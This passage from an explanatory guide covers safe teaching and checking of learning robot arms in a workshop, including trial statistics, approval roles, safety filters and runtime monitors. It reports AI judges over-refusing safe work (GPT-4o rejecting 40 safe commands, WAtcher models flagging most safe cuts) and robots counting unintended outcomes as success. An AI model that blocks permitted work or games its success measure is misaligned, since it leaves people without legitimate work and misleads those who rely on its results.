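Here r is the reward and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a single result changes the estimate. If the robot never tries an action, there is no r, and Q stays at its starting value. The robot can sometimes infer the value of an action from similar ones, but otherwise it learns that an action is bad only by performing it. Eder and colleagues conclude that a robot can break safety requirements while learning this way, which is intolerable when people work close to it.

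Failures make up a large part of the process. Nguyen and Kemp (2012), in *Autonomously Learning to Visually Detect Where Manipulation Will Succeed*, had a robot teach itself to operate light switches and drawers. Of the 1,045 attempts it used for training, 687 failed, or about two thirds. These failures were harmless, since the robot mostly missed a switch or a handle. But suppose that one attempt in 1,000 endangered anyone within reach. If somebody stood there throughout, the chance of at least one dangerous attempt would be:

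1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁴⁵ ≈ 65%

A reward that measures only the task can increase the danger. If the robot is rewarded for every housing that ends up in the fixture, it may learn to push harder when the gripper meets resistance, which could come from a tight housing or a trapped finger. In Nguyen and Kemp's experiment, the robot's test of success could not distinguish opening the top drawer from opening the one below. That hardly mattered for drawers, but it shows that a robot can count an attempt as a success without having done what the teacher wanted.

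Some robots also explore outside training sessions. SymSkill, for example, tries a random new pose after a failed grasp. The arm can therefore make a movement that nobody has seen before, at a time when the assembler may think the lesson is over.

### Human guidance

One remedy is to let a person narrow the robot's choices. Thomaz and Breazeal found in 2006 that people training a simulated robot used rewards to steer its next action as well as to judge its last one, so they changed the learning algorithm to accept guidance. As Eder and colleagues describe it, the teacher might direct the robot's attention to one object, and the robot then chooses only among actions involving that object. With this guidance, the simulated robot learned better and failed less often.

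Eder and colleagues suggest using the same mechanism to steer robots towards safe actions. However, an action can be relevant to the task and still be dangerous. Suppose the arm has 20 possible actions, two of which could trap a hand against the fixture. If it chooses at random, it has a 10% chance of picking a dangerous action each time. If the assembler directs it to the fixture, only five actions may remain, including both dangerous ones, and the chance rises to 40%. Guidance protects people only if the teacher or the system also excludes the dangerous actions.

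Safety during teaching also depends on the teacher's attention. When Thomaz and Breazeal's learner received no guidance, it went back to choosing actions at random. If the arm in the workshop did the same, it would be least predictable whenever the assembler looked away, so it would be safer for the arm to wait.

Guidance has since become effective on real robots. HIL-SERL, which Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, trains robot arms through a combination of demonstrations and trial and error. A person watches the arm practise and takes over with a hand controller when it goes wrong. Within one to two and a half hours, the arms learned to succeed almost every time at tasks such as fitting memory modules into a computer's circuit board. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots that only imitated demonstrations.

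This makes practice much more attractive for a workshop, but success and speed don't measure safety. Reimagine Robotics' figure for teaching its factory robots is also about time. An assembler two hours into a lesson may not notice a bad movement as early as an experienced researcher might. Until somebody counts contacts and near misses during such lessons, an integrator should not rely on the teacher's interventions as the main protection.

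### Learning under safety constraints

The second remedy is to state the safety requirements separately from the reward. Eder and colleagues propose this for a planner like the one Atkeson and Schaal used for the pendulum. The planner would search for ways to do the task and keep only those that meet the safety requirements, which makes the search harder. However, models of the physics involved can speed up learning, and Eder and colleagues ask whether engineers could attach the safety requirements to those models.

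In reinforcement learning, a common formulation is:

maximise E[Σ r], subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d

The first part is the total reward that the robot can expect. In the second, c is the cost of a harmful event and d is the total cost allowed. The assembler would need to know that the constraint limits only the average cost. If c is 1 for each harmful contact and d is 0.01 per attempt, the robot may still make ten harmful contacts in 1,000 attempts. The robot also has to learn which actions carry a cost, so the constraint is least reliable at the start of learning.

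Recovery RL (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) deals with part of this problem by giving the robot examples of violations before it starts to practise. The robot learns from these to recognise situations that are likely to end in a violation, and when one arises, a second policy takes over and steers it away. In an obstacle-avoidance task on a real robot, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method.

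Researchers can collect examples of violations by letting the robot bump into obstacles, but they cannot let it injure people's hands. An engineer would have to use a dummy hand, a simulation or a fixed rule such as "never go below this height while anyone is near". A fixed rule is easier to check, and a separate controller can enforce it from the first movement. Learned constraints are better suited to preventing damage to parts and equipment, where a few violations are acceptable.

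### Practice in simulation or virtual reality

A robot can also make its worst mistakes in simulation, where they can't hurt anyone. Eder and colleagues describe a method by Sung and Cho in which a person controls a "virtual human". A virtual learner watches this figure and then practises working with it. The results are transferred to a real robot only after this practice.

The main assumption is that the virtual workplace, including the people in it, resembles the real one closely enough. Sung and Cho's method would need a new model and new training for each person who works with the robot. Contact is particularly hard to model, and even ISO's collision formula differed considerably from the measurements on real arms. A policy that learned how hard to push in an inaccurate simulation could push too hard in the real workplace.

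Eder and colleagues also discuss mixed-reality test beds, in which engineers gradually replace some or all of the real parts with virtual models. In virtual reality, a tired or distracted person could work beside a simulated arm without danger. For the workshop, the integrator could supply a virtual copy of the bench and the listed parts, and the assembler could teach the task and watch the first attempts on a screen. But somebody would have to model each new bracket with the right edges and weight.

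SLAC, a method that Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín presented in 2025, uses simulation for only part of the learning. The robot first learns a set of basic movements in a rough simulator, through training designed to keep those movements safe. It then learns the real task by trial and error, choosing among those movements instead of commanding every joint freely. A two-armed mobile robot learned tasks involving contact in less than an hour of real practice, without demonstrations.

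This division of work is sensible because the simulator does not have to match the final task. However, it relies on movements that were safe in the simulator also being safe at the bench. A sweep of the arm that harmlessly wipes an empty table in simulation could hit someone's hand at the bench.

### Practice where nobody can be hurt

Nguyen and Kemp's robot was to practise only a few kinds of behaviour, and only in parts of the home that users had marked as safe. Its arm was compliant, meaning that it gave way when pushed, and it used touch sensors to decide when to stop.

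A person started each lesson by driving the robot to a device and pointing a green laser at it. The robot tried its behaviour at points around the laser spot until it had both succeeded and failed at least once. It then practised alone, each time choosing the point whose outcome was hardest to predict from the results so far. It trained opposite behaviours together, such as opening and closing a drawer, so it could reset the device without help.

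The robot learned to operate six devices this way, with a median of 77 training examples per behaviour. In 110 later trials, it succeeded on the first attempt in 100 and on the second in the other ten. The study did not test the safety measures. Pushing a drawer may be safe for a robot until a child puts a hand in it, and the user who marked the area could not know who would come by later.

A factory can control access better than a home can. In the workshop, the arm could practise only while a scanner detects nobody within the separation distance, and stop when somebody approaches. The assembler could demonstrate the task, then leave the bench for a break while the arm practises. Keeping people away depends less on what the robot has learned than the other three remedies do, so it should be the basic protection during trial and error. Guidance and simulation can then reduce the number of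 attempts.

Some hazards remain even when people keep their distance, because an arm that makes a mistake while practising can throw a part or cause damage to the fixture that nobody notices until later. The bench may need a screen, and the assembler should inspect the bench before going back to work.

### A teaching procedure for the workshop

The following procedure is for a new housing on the integrator's list. Its speeds and numbers of attempts are examples, and the integrator would set the actual values after measuring the arm.

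1. **Prepare the bench.** The assembler clears away loose tools, asks other people to leave the area and weighs one housing. The arm reads the code on the bin and loads the right payload and tool settings. If the code or weight does not match, the lesson ends there.
2. **Test the ways to stop.** The assembler moves the arm a few centimetres in manual mode and lets go of the enabling device, then repeats the test with a hard squeeze. The assembler also checks that the brake-release switch is within reach of either hand.
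3. **Guide the arm.** The assembler leads it from the bin to the fixture, with one hand on the guiding handle and the other away from the gripper. The controller limits the speed to 100 millimetres per second, and to 50 near the fixture.
4. **Watch the first attempts without a part.** The assembler stands to one side, holds the enabling device and presses the start button for each attempt. The gripper stays empty until the arm has followed an acceptable path five times in a row.
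5. **Watch the attempts with a part.** These run at the same low speeds. The assembler never reaches in while the arm is moving, even to save a part that is about to fall.
6. **Correct the arm only after it has stopped.** Touching the guiding handle switches off the policy. After the correction, the assembler steps back and presses the start button again.
7. **Leave the bench for any practice by trial and error.** The scanner must be active, and the arm may practise only within the movement space that the integrator has approved.
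8. **Freeze the policy.** The controller saves the new version and blocks automatic production with it until the workshop has checked the task.

For brackets, the integrator would first have to write the second envelope. The assembler could then teach with a plastic copy that has rounded edges and its own payload entry, and switch to a real bracket only once the arm moves reliably. Early mistakes would be much less likely to cut anyone.

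The assembler should let go of the enabling device, or press the emergency stop during practice, at any of these signs:

- The arm heads towards a person or leaves the space between the bin and the fixture.
- The gripper keeps pushing after the housing has met resistance.
- The housing slips, tilts or sticks out further than usual.
- The arm pauses after a failed grasp and then tries from a new direction.
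- The display shows the wrong part, tool or payload.
- Somebody else comes within reach.
- The assembler can no longer tell what the arm is about to do.

Some of these signs will be harmless, and a new direction may even be the right way to pick up the part. The assembler should still stop first and investigate afterwards, because repeating an attempt takes only a few seconds. If the same sign appears three times, more corrections are unlikely to fix the problem, and the assembler should call the integrator.

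## Checking a learned task before it is put to use

When the lesson ends, the controller saves the new policy and blocks its use in production until the workshop has checked the task. The check is needed even if the assembler has moved the arm from the bin to the fixture many times without hurting anyone, because the policy will choose the movements in production, and so far only the assembler's own movements have been shown to be safe.

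### Why a safe demonstration does not make a safe task

Atkeson and Schaal's pendulum experiment showed that a robot may move quite differently from the person who taught it. Eder and colleagues explain that copying a demonstrated movement is often not enough to perform the task, so the robot has to learn the movement's purpose and find its own way to achieve it. The more the robot's body differs from the teacher's, the more likely its movements are to differ.

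Hand guiding keeps the difference between the demonstrated movement and the robot's own movement small, because the assembler moves the robot's arm directly. But the assembler moves it slowly and may carry some of the load, so the robot may overshoot when it repeats the path at production speed. The difference can be much larger when the robot is taught by video. A person reaching into the fixture keeps the elbow close to the body, but a robot arm can reach the same spot with its elbow out over the walkway.

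The policy also has to deal with situations that nobody demonstrated, such as a housing lying upside down in a corner of the bin. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026) describes how one current model, FLUX-mimic, does this. The model predicts 20 small movements at a time from camera images. The robot carries out the first eight, and the model then predicts again from new images. Each prediction starts as random noise that the model gradually turns into movements, so identical scenes can lead to slightly different paths.

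### Five checks, from cheap to expensive

A workshop should start with the cheapest check, because a task that fails it doesn't need to go through the others. The table gives rough cost estimates for a bench like the assembler's.

| Check | Cost | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the task with the envelope | Seconds | Unlisted parts, the wrong gripper, a bin in the wrong place | Wrong labels; a permitted task that the robot has learned badly |
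| Replay in simulation | Minutes, once somebody has modelled the bench | Collisions with modelled objects; movements outside the permitted space | Real contact forces; anything missing from the model |
| Formal verification of the task program | Seconds, once an engineer has written the rules | Forbidden steps, or steps in a dangerous order | The path between steps; false information about the part |
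| Supervised trial runs | Hours | Slips, bad grasps and common dangerous movements | Rare movements; what people will do around the arm |
| Contact measurement | Hours, with special equipment and a trained person | Too much force or pressure at the measured places | Places that nobody measured; cuts |

For the envelope comparison, software checks the part code, weight, gripper and bin position from the lesson against the integrator's list. This check covers only what the assembler taught, and the policy may do more. A policy trained on housings may also grasp a bracket, or a glove left in the bin. During the trial runs, the assembler should put a few harmless wrong objects in the bin, such as a rubber copy of a bracket, and see whether the arm picks them up.

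### Hazard analyses drafted by language models

If the comparison shows something new, someone has to look for new hazards. A small workshop may be tempted to ask a language model to do this, and several research groups have built tools for the purpose.

Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes a tool that keeps a safety engineer in charge. The engineer writes a short description of the system, a language model expands it and adds requirements, and the engineer corrects the result before the model proposes hazards. On a limited case from collaborative manufacturing, the tool produced better hazard lists than an ordinary language model and took less of the experts' time than a workshop would. Its lists were still less complete than those the experts made on their own.

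Other results vary widely. *Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly* reports a hazard recall score of 92 for a system that drew on a structured database of safety standards. Hazard recall is the share of reference hazards that a system finds. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19% to 37% of the generated scenarios made sense. The models also favoured procedural safeguards, which depend most on the person at risk. Such a model might recommend gloves and a warning for the bracket when the workshop needs a gripper that covers the edge.

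Language models seem better at describing a hazard than at judging its risk. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on hazard analyses that certified engineers had written for car projects. The models usually identified who was at risk, but often left out details that affect the danger, such as a slippery road or a bend. They were poor at assigning the risk class, with a best score of 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare and common classes equal weight.

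Many of the errors came from misjudging how well a driver could avoid the harm, which corresponds roughly to the "avoidance" entry in the workshop's assessment. A few fixed rules judged this better than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of hazards they wrongly placed in the class without special safety requirements from 14.9% to 41.0%. All the cases involved one kind of car malfunction, and newer models may do better, but an assembler has no way to tell whether a risk class has been judged well.

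A draft hazard list can also influence the person who reviews it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that reviewers tend to look for the kinds of hazard already on the list, spend their time verifying its entries, doubt their own additions and get less time from managers. It models these four effects as multiplying, so if each left a reviewer with 80% of their ability to find hazards, together they would leave 0.8⁴, or 41%. The theory uses estimated values, not measured ones, although it draws on well-established research into how people rely on automation.

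Siddique's framework suggests having a person list the hazards before seeing the model's list. At the bench, the integrator could write down the dangers of the new part and then ask the model what is missing. The question could describe the part by its physical properties, since the system in *ARGOS* (2026) breaks each object down this way before it looks for hazards. The description "metal, heavy, thin edge" is more likely than "bracket" to lead the model to list cuts as a hazard. The workshop should also record which version of the model it used. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a hazard analysis of such tools, includes unlogged model calls and reports that go out with unresolved errors among the dangers.

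### Replay in simulation

With a simulator, the workshop can test a policy on hundreds of starting bin arrangements overnight. Eder and colleagues propose doing at least a first safety check in simulation and transferring a policy to the real robot only if it passes.

Simulation has become good at ranking policies. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review, cites a learned video simulator whose scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with their real-world scores, where 1 is perfect. But simulated success rates can still be far from the real ones. In *SimFoundry* (2026), two policies stacked dishes in every real trial but in only 34% and 64% of simulated ones. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies scored slightly higher in simulation than in reality.

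Simulation has been much less reliable for predicting safety than for predicting task success. *MANIGUARD* (2026) tested three policies in matching simulated and real scenes, with 30 runs in each of 12 combinations of policy, scene and condition. The correlation between simulation and reality was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. However, the same types of violation occurred in both settings. For example, one policy opened a drawer only after knocking an object over, both in simulation and on the real arm.

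A workshop can use a simulator to learn which dangerous movements to look for at the bench, but finding none in simulation is weak evidence of how often the real arm will make them.

### Formal verification

Formal verification aims to prove that a learned task obeys the safety rules, rather than checking it on examples. It suits tasks that consist of named steps, such as "pick a housing, move to the fixture, release it". A checker works out the state of the robot and its surroundings after each step and determines whether the rules hold throughout.

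Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, use three kinds of rule. For a plan with actions a₁ to a_L and states s₀ to s_L, the checker confirms that:

- every state sᵢ satisfies each *invariant*, such as "the gripper is below chest height";
- the state sᵢ₋₁ satisfies the *guard* of the next action aᵢ, such as "the part is on the list" before a pick;
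- no state satisfies an *abort condition*, such as "a person is in the walkway".

A plan to pick a bracket would fail the guard at its first step, before the arm moved.

SafeGate first uses a language model to search for hazards, considering the task, the surroundings and the person served. Fixed rules then authorise the command, reject it or ask a person for missing information. In a test with 230 written commands, SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe ones and 77 of the 83 safe ones. Two earlier systems that relied on rules written in advance authorised 26 and 39 of the unsafe commands. GPT-4o working alone also authorised no unsafe commands, but it did not authorise 40 of the safe ones, and an assembler would soon look for a way around a check that blocked so much safe work. SafeGate did less well with ambiguous commands, asking for clarification only 28% of the time.

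The proof depends on an accurate description of the world. If somebody has put brackets in a bin labelled "housings", the checker will still prove that picking a housing is safe, even though the robot will pick up a bracket. The checker also treats "move to the fixture" as a single step, so it does not check the path the arm takes. A policy that turns images directly into movements may have no named steps, in which case the checker can verify the instruction but not the movement.

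### Trial runs: 31 successes in 40

Trial runs test the real arm with real parts. The study of FLUX-mimic by Chisari and colleagues at BMW and the Swiss start-up mimic robotics shows what they can establish. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026), the preprint first appeared on 11 November 2026.

The robot had two arms with human-like hands. It had to pick foam strut covers from a bin and place them in a narrow row from left to right, with the yellow side down. People demonstrated the task by operating the robot remotely. The researchers trained separate versions of the policy on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours of demonstrations. They ran each version 40 times in a dedicated cell with uniform lighting and background, and designed the runs to cover five arrangements equally. A run counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole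 task, and the researchers stopped any run if the robot was stuck for 30 seconds.

The robot succeeded in 18 of 40 runs after one hour of demonstrations, 31 after two hours, 38 after eight and 37 after all 32. The last 24 hours of teaching therefore made no clear difference.

The result after two hours is 31/40 = 0.775, or 77.5%. Because 40 runs are a small sample, the true success rate could be noticeably higher or lower. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% interval by finding the two rates at which the result would be only just plausible:

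- At a true rate of about 61.5%, the chance of 31 or more successes is 2.5%.
- At a true rate of about 89.2%, the chance of 31 or fewer successes is 2.5%.

In symbols, the lower limit is the value of p that solves

Σₖ₌₃₁⁴⁰ C(40, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁴⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025

and the upper limit solves the same equation with the sum running from 0 to 31. The true rate therefore probably lies between 62% and 89%. Chisari and colleagues use a different method, which treats all success rates as equally likely before the test, and it leads to nearly the same range.

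The interval accounts for chance but not for changes in conditions, such as a different bin or evening light. The two hours also exclude the model's earlier training on general video and almost 296 hours of industrial recordings, which included the strut-cover task. As MoveTheNeedle.news points out, nobody yet knows how much practice the model would need for a job that was not in its training data, so a workshop teaching a completely new part should not count on 77.5% after two hours.

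### Failing the task and harming someone

Chisari and colleagues counted completed tasks and did not report forces, collisions or near misses, so their 31 successes and nine failures do not measure the risk of injury. A robot can complete the task dangerously, for example by sweeping its arm through the place where the assembler usually rests a hand before setting the housing perfectly in the fixture. It can also fail without hurting anyone, as when the housing falls back into the bin.

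*ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) measured both task success and safety in robots controlled by language models. On two hazardous tasks involving people, three of the models reached success rates of 87% to 94% without help, but none of the completions were safe.

The workshop should therefore keep two counts during trial runs, one of failed tasks and one of dangerous movements. A movement is dangerous if it could have injured somebody standing or reaching where people normally do, even if nobody was there at the time. The chance of a contact in one cycle is then

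P(contact) = P(dangerous movement) × P(person in the way, given that movement)

If the arm moves safely in 99.9% of cycles, it makes a dangerous movement once in 1,000. If somebody's hand is in the way one time in ten, contact will occur about once in 10,000 cycles. At 120 housings an hour, the arm completes 960 cycles in an eight-hour shift, so the assembler could expect a contact roughly every ten shifts.

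The second factor is hard to estimate in a trial. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) analysed recordings of industrial work and found that identical scenarios could have different hazard outcomes depending on what the person did. An assembler who stands to one side during a trial, with a hand on the enabling device, behaves differently from one who is trying to finish an order.

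### How many trials would be enough

If a dangerous movement has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the workshop needs enough clean runs to make that chance at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, this gives n ≥ 2,995, so it takes about 3,000 runs without a dangerous movement to conclude that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one dangerous movement occurs, the number of runs needed rises to about 4,700.

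Forty runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 7.2%. The same formula applies to software checks. SafeGate caught all 100 unsafe commands it was tested on, but it could still miss up to 3% of similar ones.

At 30 seconds a run, 3,000 runs take 25 hours. A firm might accept that for a job that will last for years, but probably not for one the assembler taught in an afternoon. Each further correction also produces a new policy, so the earlier runs no longer count fully as evidence about it.

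Safety functions have to meet a far stricter standard. ISO accepts a limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for the safety functions of robots. Showing by trials alone that a policy stays below that limit would take about 6.8 million hours without a dangerous failure, or roughly 770 years. Even large laboratories cannot get close to that total. One experiment in *Models Matter* (2026), a study of tasks that involve physical contact, ran 22 robots for 68 days and included about 15,000 hours of learning trials. Even without a dangerous failure, those hours would only show that the failure rate was below 450 times the ISO limit.

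Engineers justify relying on a safety function by citing the known failure rates of its components, its duplicate channels and its automatic self-tests. There is no comparable evidence for a learned policy. Trial runs can show that the robot does the task and can reveal dangerous movements that happen often, but protection against rare ones has to come from safety functions that do not depend on the policy.

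### Measuring contact on a path that varies

Contact measurement catches problems an observer cannot see, such as a wrong payload setting or a fixture that is stiffer than expected. But a policy has no fixed tightest spot to measure, and the closest approach during the trials does not reliably predict the closest approach in production.

If all runs come from the same policy under the same conditions, each is equally likely to be the one that passes closest to the fixture. After n trial runs, the chance that the closest approach will occur in the next m runs is

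m / (n + m)

With 40 trial runs and a first production shift of 960 cycles, the chance that the arm will come closer to the fixture during the shift than it did in any trial is 960/1,000, or 96%. The integrator should therefore measure at the boundary that the safety controller enforces, because the policy cannot take the arm past it. The workshop then does not have to repeat the measurements after every lesson with a listed part.

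### What a non-expert can judge

The assembler knows things about the bench that no outside expert does, such as where people put their hands when in a hurry and which parts arrive with burrs. The assembler can also see whether a part slips or the arm moves somewhere unexpected. It is much harder to judge what the arm will do with arrangements nobody has tried.

*Quantifying teaching behaviour in robot learning from demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2020) reports two experiments, with 30 and 36 participants, in which people had trouble choosing demonstrations from which the robot could learn effectively. Feedback on their teaching improved its efficiency by roughly 170% to 180% compared with unguided teaching. People may also choose trial runs that resemble their demonstrations, and those runs are the most likely to go well, so the software should pick the test positions instead.

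People may also trust a robot after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide participants through a building and then staged a fire emergency. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half of them had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. An assembler with time to think is in a different situation from someone in a smoke-filled corridor, but the experiment is still a reason not to assume that seeing a few failures will make the assembler cautious.

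Better displays might help, but researchers have mostly measured how people feel about them. *Virtual Barriers in Augmented Reality for Safe and Effective Human-Robot Cooperation* (2021) tested a system that shows safety boundaries in the user's view of the workspace. The 13 participants, six of whom had never programmed a robot, reported feeling safer with it than with an ordinary screen and finished the task faster. The ratings do not show whether participants noticed more hazards, and a display that only makes people feel safer could add to overtrust.

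*Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings* (2026) describes a system that uses an image-interpreting model to look for hazards in a virtual workplace and shows a warning when the user approaches one. *LLM-Supported Safety Annotation in High-Risk Environments* reports a user study of a similar system, in which users found the warnings clear and were satisfied, but had moderate trust in the system. That level of trust seems about right, since the system may miss hazards.

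A paper form can help too. In SafeWork NSW's *Guidelines for Safe Collaborative Robot Design and Implementation*, every checklist question answered "no" or "unsure" has to go into the risk assessment for individual analysis. This lets a non-expert admit doubt without having to work out the answer. For trial runs, the questions should be about things that the assembler can see:

- Did the part ever stick out beyond the gripper's fingers?
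- Did the arm pass through a place where you put your hands during normal work?
- Did the gripper keep pushing after the part had stopped moving?
- Did the arm pick up, or try to pick up, anything other than the listed part?
- Did the arm do anything that you could not explain?

### Who should approve the task

The workshop could give the decision to the assembler, a trained colleague, an expert who works remotely, or software. Each would make different mistakes.

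| Approver | Main advantage | Main weakness | Suitable role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assembler who taught the task | Knows the job and sees every run | Wants the task to work, and may not recognise unfamiliar hazards | May reject any task, but not approve one alone |
| A trained colleague | Can inspect the bench without having invested in the lesson | May share the assembler's habits; a small firm may have nobody suitable | Approves listed parts within the envelope |
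| A remote expert | Knows the hazards and the limits | Sees only what the camera and the logs show; may take hours to reply | Decides whenever somebody answers "unsure" |
| Software | Applies the same test every time, even on a busy day | Tests only what it can measure | Blocks tasks outside the envelope |

Software is best at refusing tasks for definite reasons, such as an unlisted code or a wrong weight, and is less reliable when it has to interpret a scene. *WAtcher* (2026) tested AI models as judges of proposed robot movements, using pairs in which a knife made the same cut but the person's hand was in a different place. Eight of the models detected every dangerous cut, but seven of those eight also flagged at least 86% of the safe ones, because they reacted to the knife rather than the position of the hand. With brackets, such a judge might reject every path, which would not help in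 choosing a safe one.

A remote expert is limited by what the camera shows. Perlman, Sacks and Barak (2014), in *Hazard recognition and risk perception in construction*, found that people identified more hazards when they explored a virtual building site than when they worked from photographs and documents. A remote expert should therefore ask the assembler to move a live camera around the bench, instead of deciding from a few pictures.

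A second approver helps only to the extent that the two approvers miss different hazards. If the assembler and a colleague each miss 30% of hazards, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If neither has learned that a hot part can burn during a slow, gentle touch, both will miss that hazard every time. The colleague should inspect the task before seeing the assembler's answers, for the same reason that the integrator should list hazards before reading a language model's draft.

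The most sensible arrangement for this workshop is to let anyone reject a task but require both the software and a trained colleague to approve it. Any task that falls outside the envelope or receives an answer of "unsure" goes to the integrator, who can act as the remote expert. If the firm has no trained colleague, the integrator has to approve every new task. This is slower, but still quicker than a full reassessment when the part is on the list.

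### The decision on the bracket

A new housing from the integrator's list could pass under this arrangement. The software confirms the code, weight and gripper, and the simulator shows no collisions. The assembler then runs 40 trials from positions the software chose, and the colleague watches some and finds no dangerous movements. The colleague can approve the task the same afternoon because the integrator already measured contact at the boundary of the movement space when setting up the envelope.

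The workshop should reject the bracket at the first check, because its code is not on the list and its edges are sharper than the envelope allows. An edge could injure someone's hand. The assembler may object that the arm has just placed 40 brackets out of 40, but those runs measured only how well it places them. The record may well be genuine, and the arm may even handle metal brackets more reliably than housings, because they are stiff and easy to grip. Contact measurement would not show whether the edges are safe either, because its limits are for blunt parts.

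More trials will not change the decision. The assembler should send the integrator a sample bracket and the recordings of the trial runs, which show where hands come close to edges. The controller keeps the bracket policy locked, and the assembler moves the brackets by hand, until the integrator has written the second envelope.

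## Filtering and monitoring a learned task while it runs

A housing task can pass its 40 trial runs and still include dangerous movements too rare to show up in them. The workshop can deal with these by checking the arm while it works, so part of the assurance takes place in operation.

### Just-in-time certification

Rushby (2007) worked out this idea for software in general in *Just-in-Time Certification*. He starts with systems that configure themselves when installed. The configuration data for an aircraft's shared computers could run to 50,000 lines, and there are far too many possible configurations to test. But each system loads only one. If a program can check that one against the safety requirements just before it takes effect, nobody has to examine the others.

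He then extends the idea to behaviour:

1. Engineers write the safety requirements in a form that a computer can check, such as a protocol that every action must follow.
2. A tool derives a monitor from the requirements, using much the same techniques as formal verification.
3. While the system runs, the monitor compares each action with the requirements and blocks any action that would violate them.

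Only calculations can be done this way while the robot is running, because people still have to make the judgements. A monitor in the workshop can check that a part weighs less than 400 grams, but a person has to decide beforehand that an edge with a radius of 2 millimetres is blunt enough.

Rushby (2008) notes in *Runtime Certification* that developers often settle a system's final form only when they assemble, load or run it. A robot that learns on the shop floor is a clear example, and Eder and colleagues suggest two ways to apply runtime certification to it. Safety requirements could constrain the learning so that the robot can acquire only safe tasks. Alternatively, or as well, a tool could generate a monitor for each learned task. Eder and colleagues also ask whether such monitors could be based on models of a task's physics with safety requirements attached.

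Much still has to be proved in advance. Rushby wants engineers to show at design time that each component's model matches its real behaviour, that the models agree with one another, and that together they satisfy the safety claims. For the workshop, the integrator would also have to show that the sensors report a violation early enough and that the arm always has a safe way to respond. Writing the requirement may be the hardest step. A controller can't measure "nobody gets cut", so the integrator has to replace it with something like "the arm lifts only listed parts", which protects people only from the hazards it covers.

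### Safety filters and control barrier functions

A monitor that can only block an action would stop the arm often. A safety filter changes the command as little as possible and lets the work continue. Many filters use a control barrier function, written h(x), which measures how far the current situation x is from violating a condition. The safe set contains all situations in which

h(x) ≥ 0

To keep the arm inside this set, the filter limits how fast h may fall:

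dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a rate constant that the integrator chooses. Far from the boundary, h is large and the arm may approach quickly. The permitted approach speed falls as h shrinks and reaches zero at the boundary. If the policy asks for velocity u_p, the filter finds the velocity u closest to u_p that meets the condition.

Take a person 0.5 metres from the gripper, a minimum distance of 0.3 metres and a rate constant of 2 per second. Then

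h = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 m

dh/dt ≥ −2 × 0.2 = −0.4 m/s

If the person stands still, the arm may approach at no more than 0.4 metres per second. The policy commands 0.6, so the filter cuts this to 0.4. If the arm keeps approaching at the limit, which falls as the arm gets closer, its distance from the person drops to about 0.33 metres after one second and never reaches 0.3.

The limit applies to how fast the distance shrinks, so the person's own movement uses up part of it. If the person leans in at 0.3 metres per second, the arm may approach at only 0.1. If they walk in at 1.6 metres per second, the arm has to retreat at 1.2, which it may be unable to do with a wall behind it. The calculation also assumes that the arm changes speed at once, but at 0.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds uses up 6 centimetres of the distance. A filter therefore complements speed and separation monitoring,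 which accounts for stopping time and for people who walk in.

A filter also changes the situations the policy encounters. It can hold the arm in a posture that never occurred during the lesson, and the policy may respond badly or keep pushing against the limit without making progress. Trial runs should therefore take place with the filter switched on.

#### When the sensed distance is wrong

The guarantee applies to the distance the sensors report. If the person is really 0.35 metres away but the sensors report 0.5, the filter still allows 0.4 metres per second, four times the correct limit of 0.1. If the error stays the same, the arm will settle 0.15 metres from the person, half the required minimum.

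If a sensor's maximum error is known, the integrator can subtract it from the measurement. With a possible error of 5 centimetres, the permitted speed in the example falls to 2 × (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.3) = 0.3 metres per second. A broken sensor's error has no known limit. Rushby describes a remedy in which each sensor reports an interval that should contain the true value. To tolerate f faulty sensors, the system needs 2f + 1 sensors in total, so three can tolerate one fault. Suppose they report 0.45–0.55, 0.48–0.60 and 0.80–0.90 metres. If at most one is faulty, at least two intervals contain the true value, so it must lie where two overlap, between 0.48 and 0.55. The filter should use the lower end, 0.48, and allow 0.36 metres per second.

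This works only if the sensors fail independently. If a stack of bins hides the assembler's arm from all three, they will all give the same wrong reading. If they detect nobody, the filter can't limit the robot's distance from the assembler.

### Detecting that the policy is failing

A filter enforces conditions that someone has written down. Other monitors look for signs that the policy is failing or about to fail, whatever the reason. Most recent work on these monitors concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements.

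*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes detectors that find a failure in the camera images after it has happened from those that can warn before the robot moves. The second kind uses the policy's internal signals or its planned movements. For example, a policy usually plans several movements ahead, then replans. If the new plan conflicts with the old one, the policy may have lost control of the task. Very small movements can mean that it is stuck.

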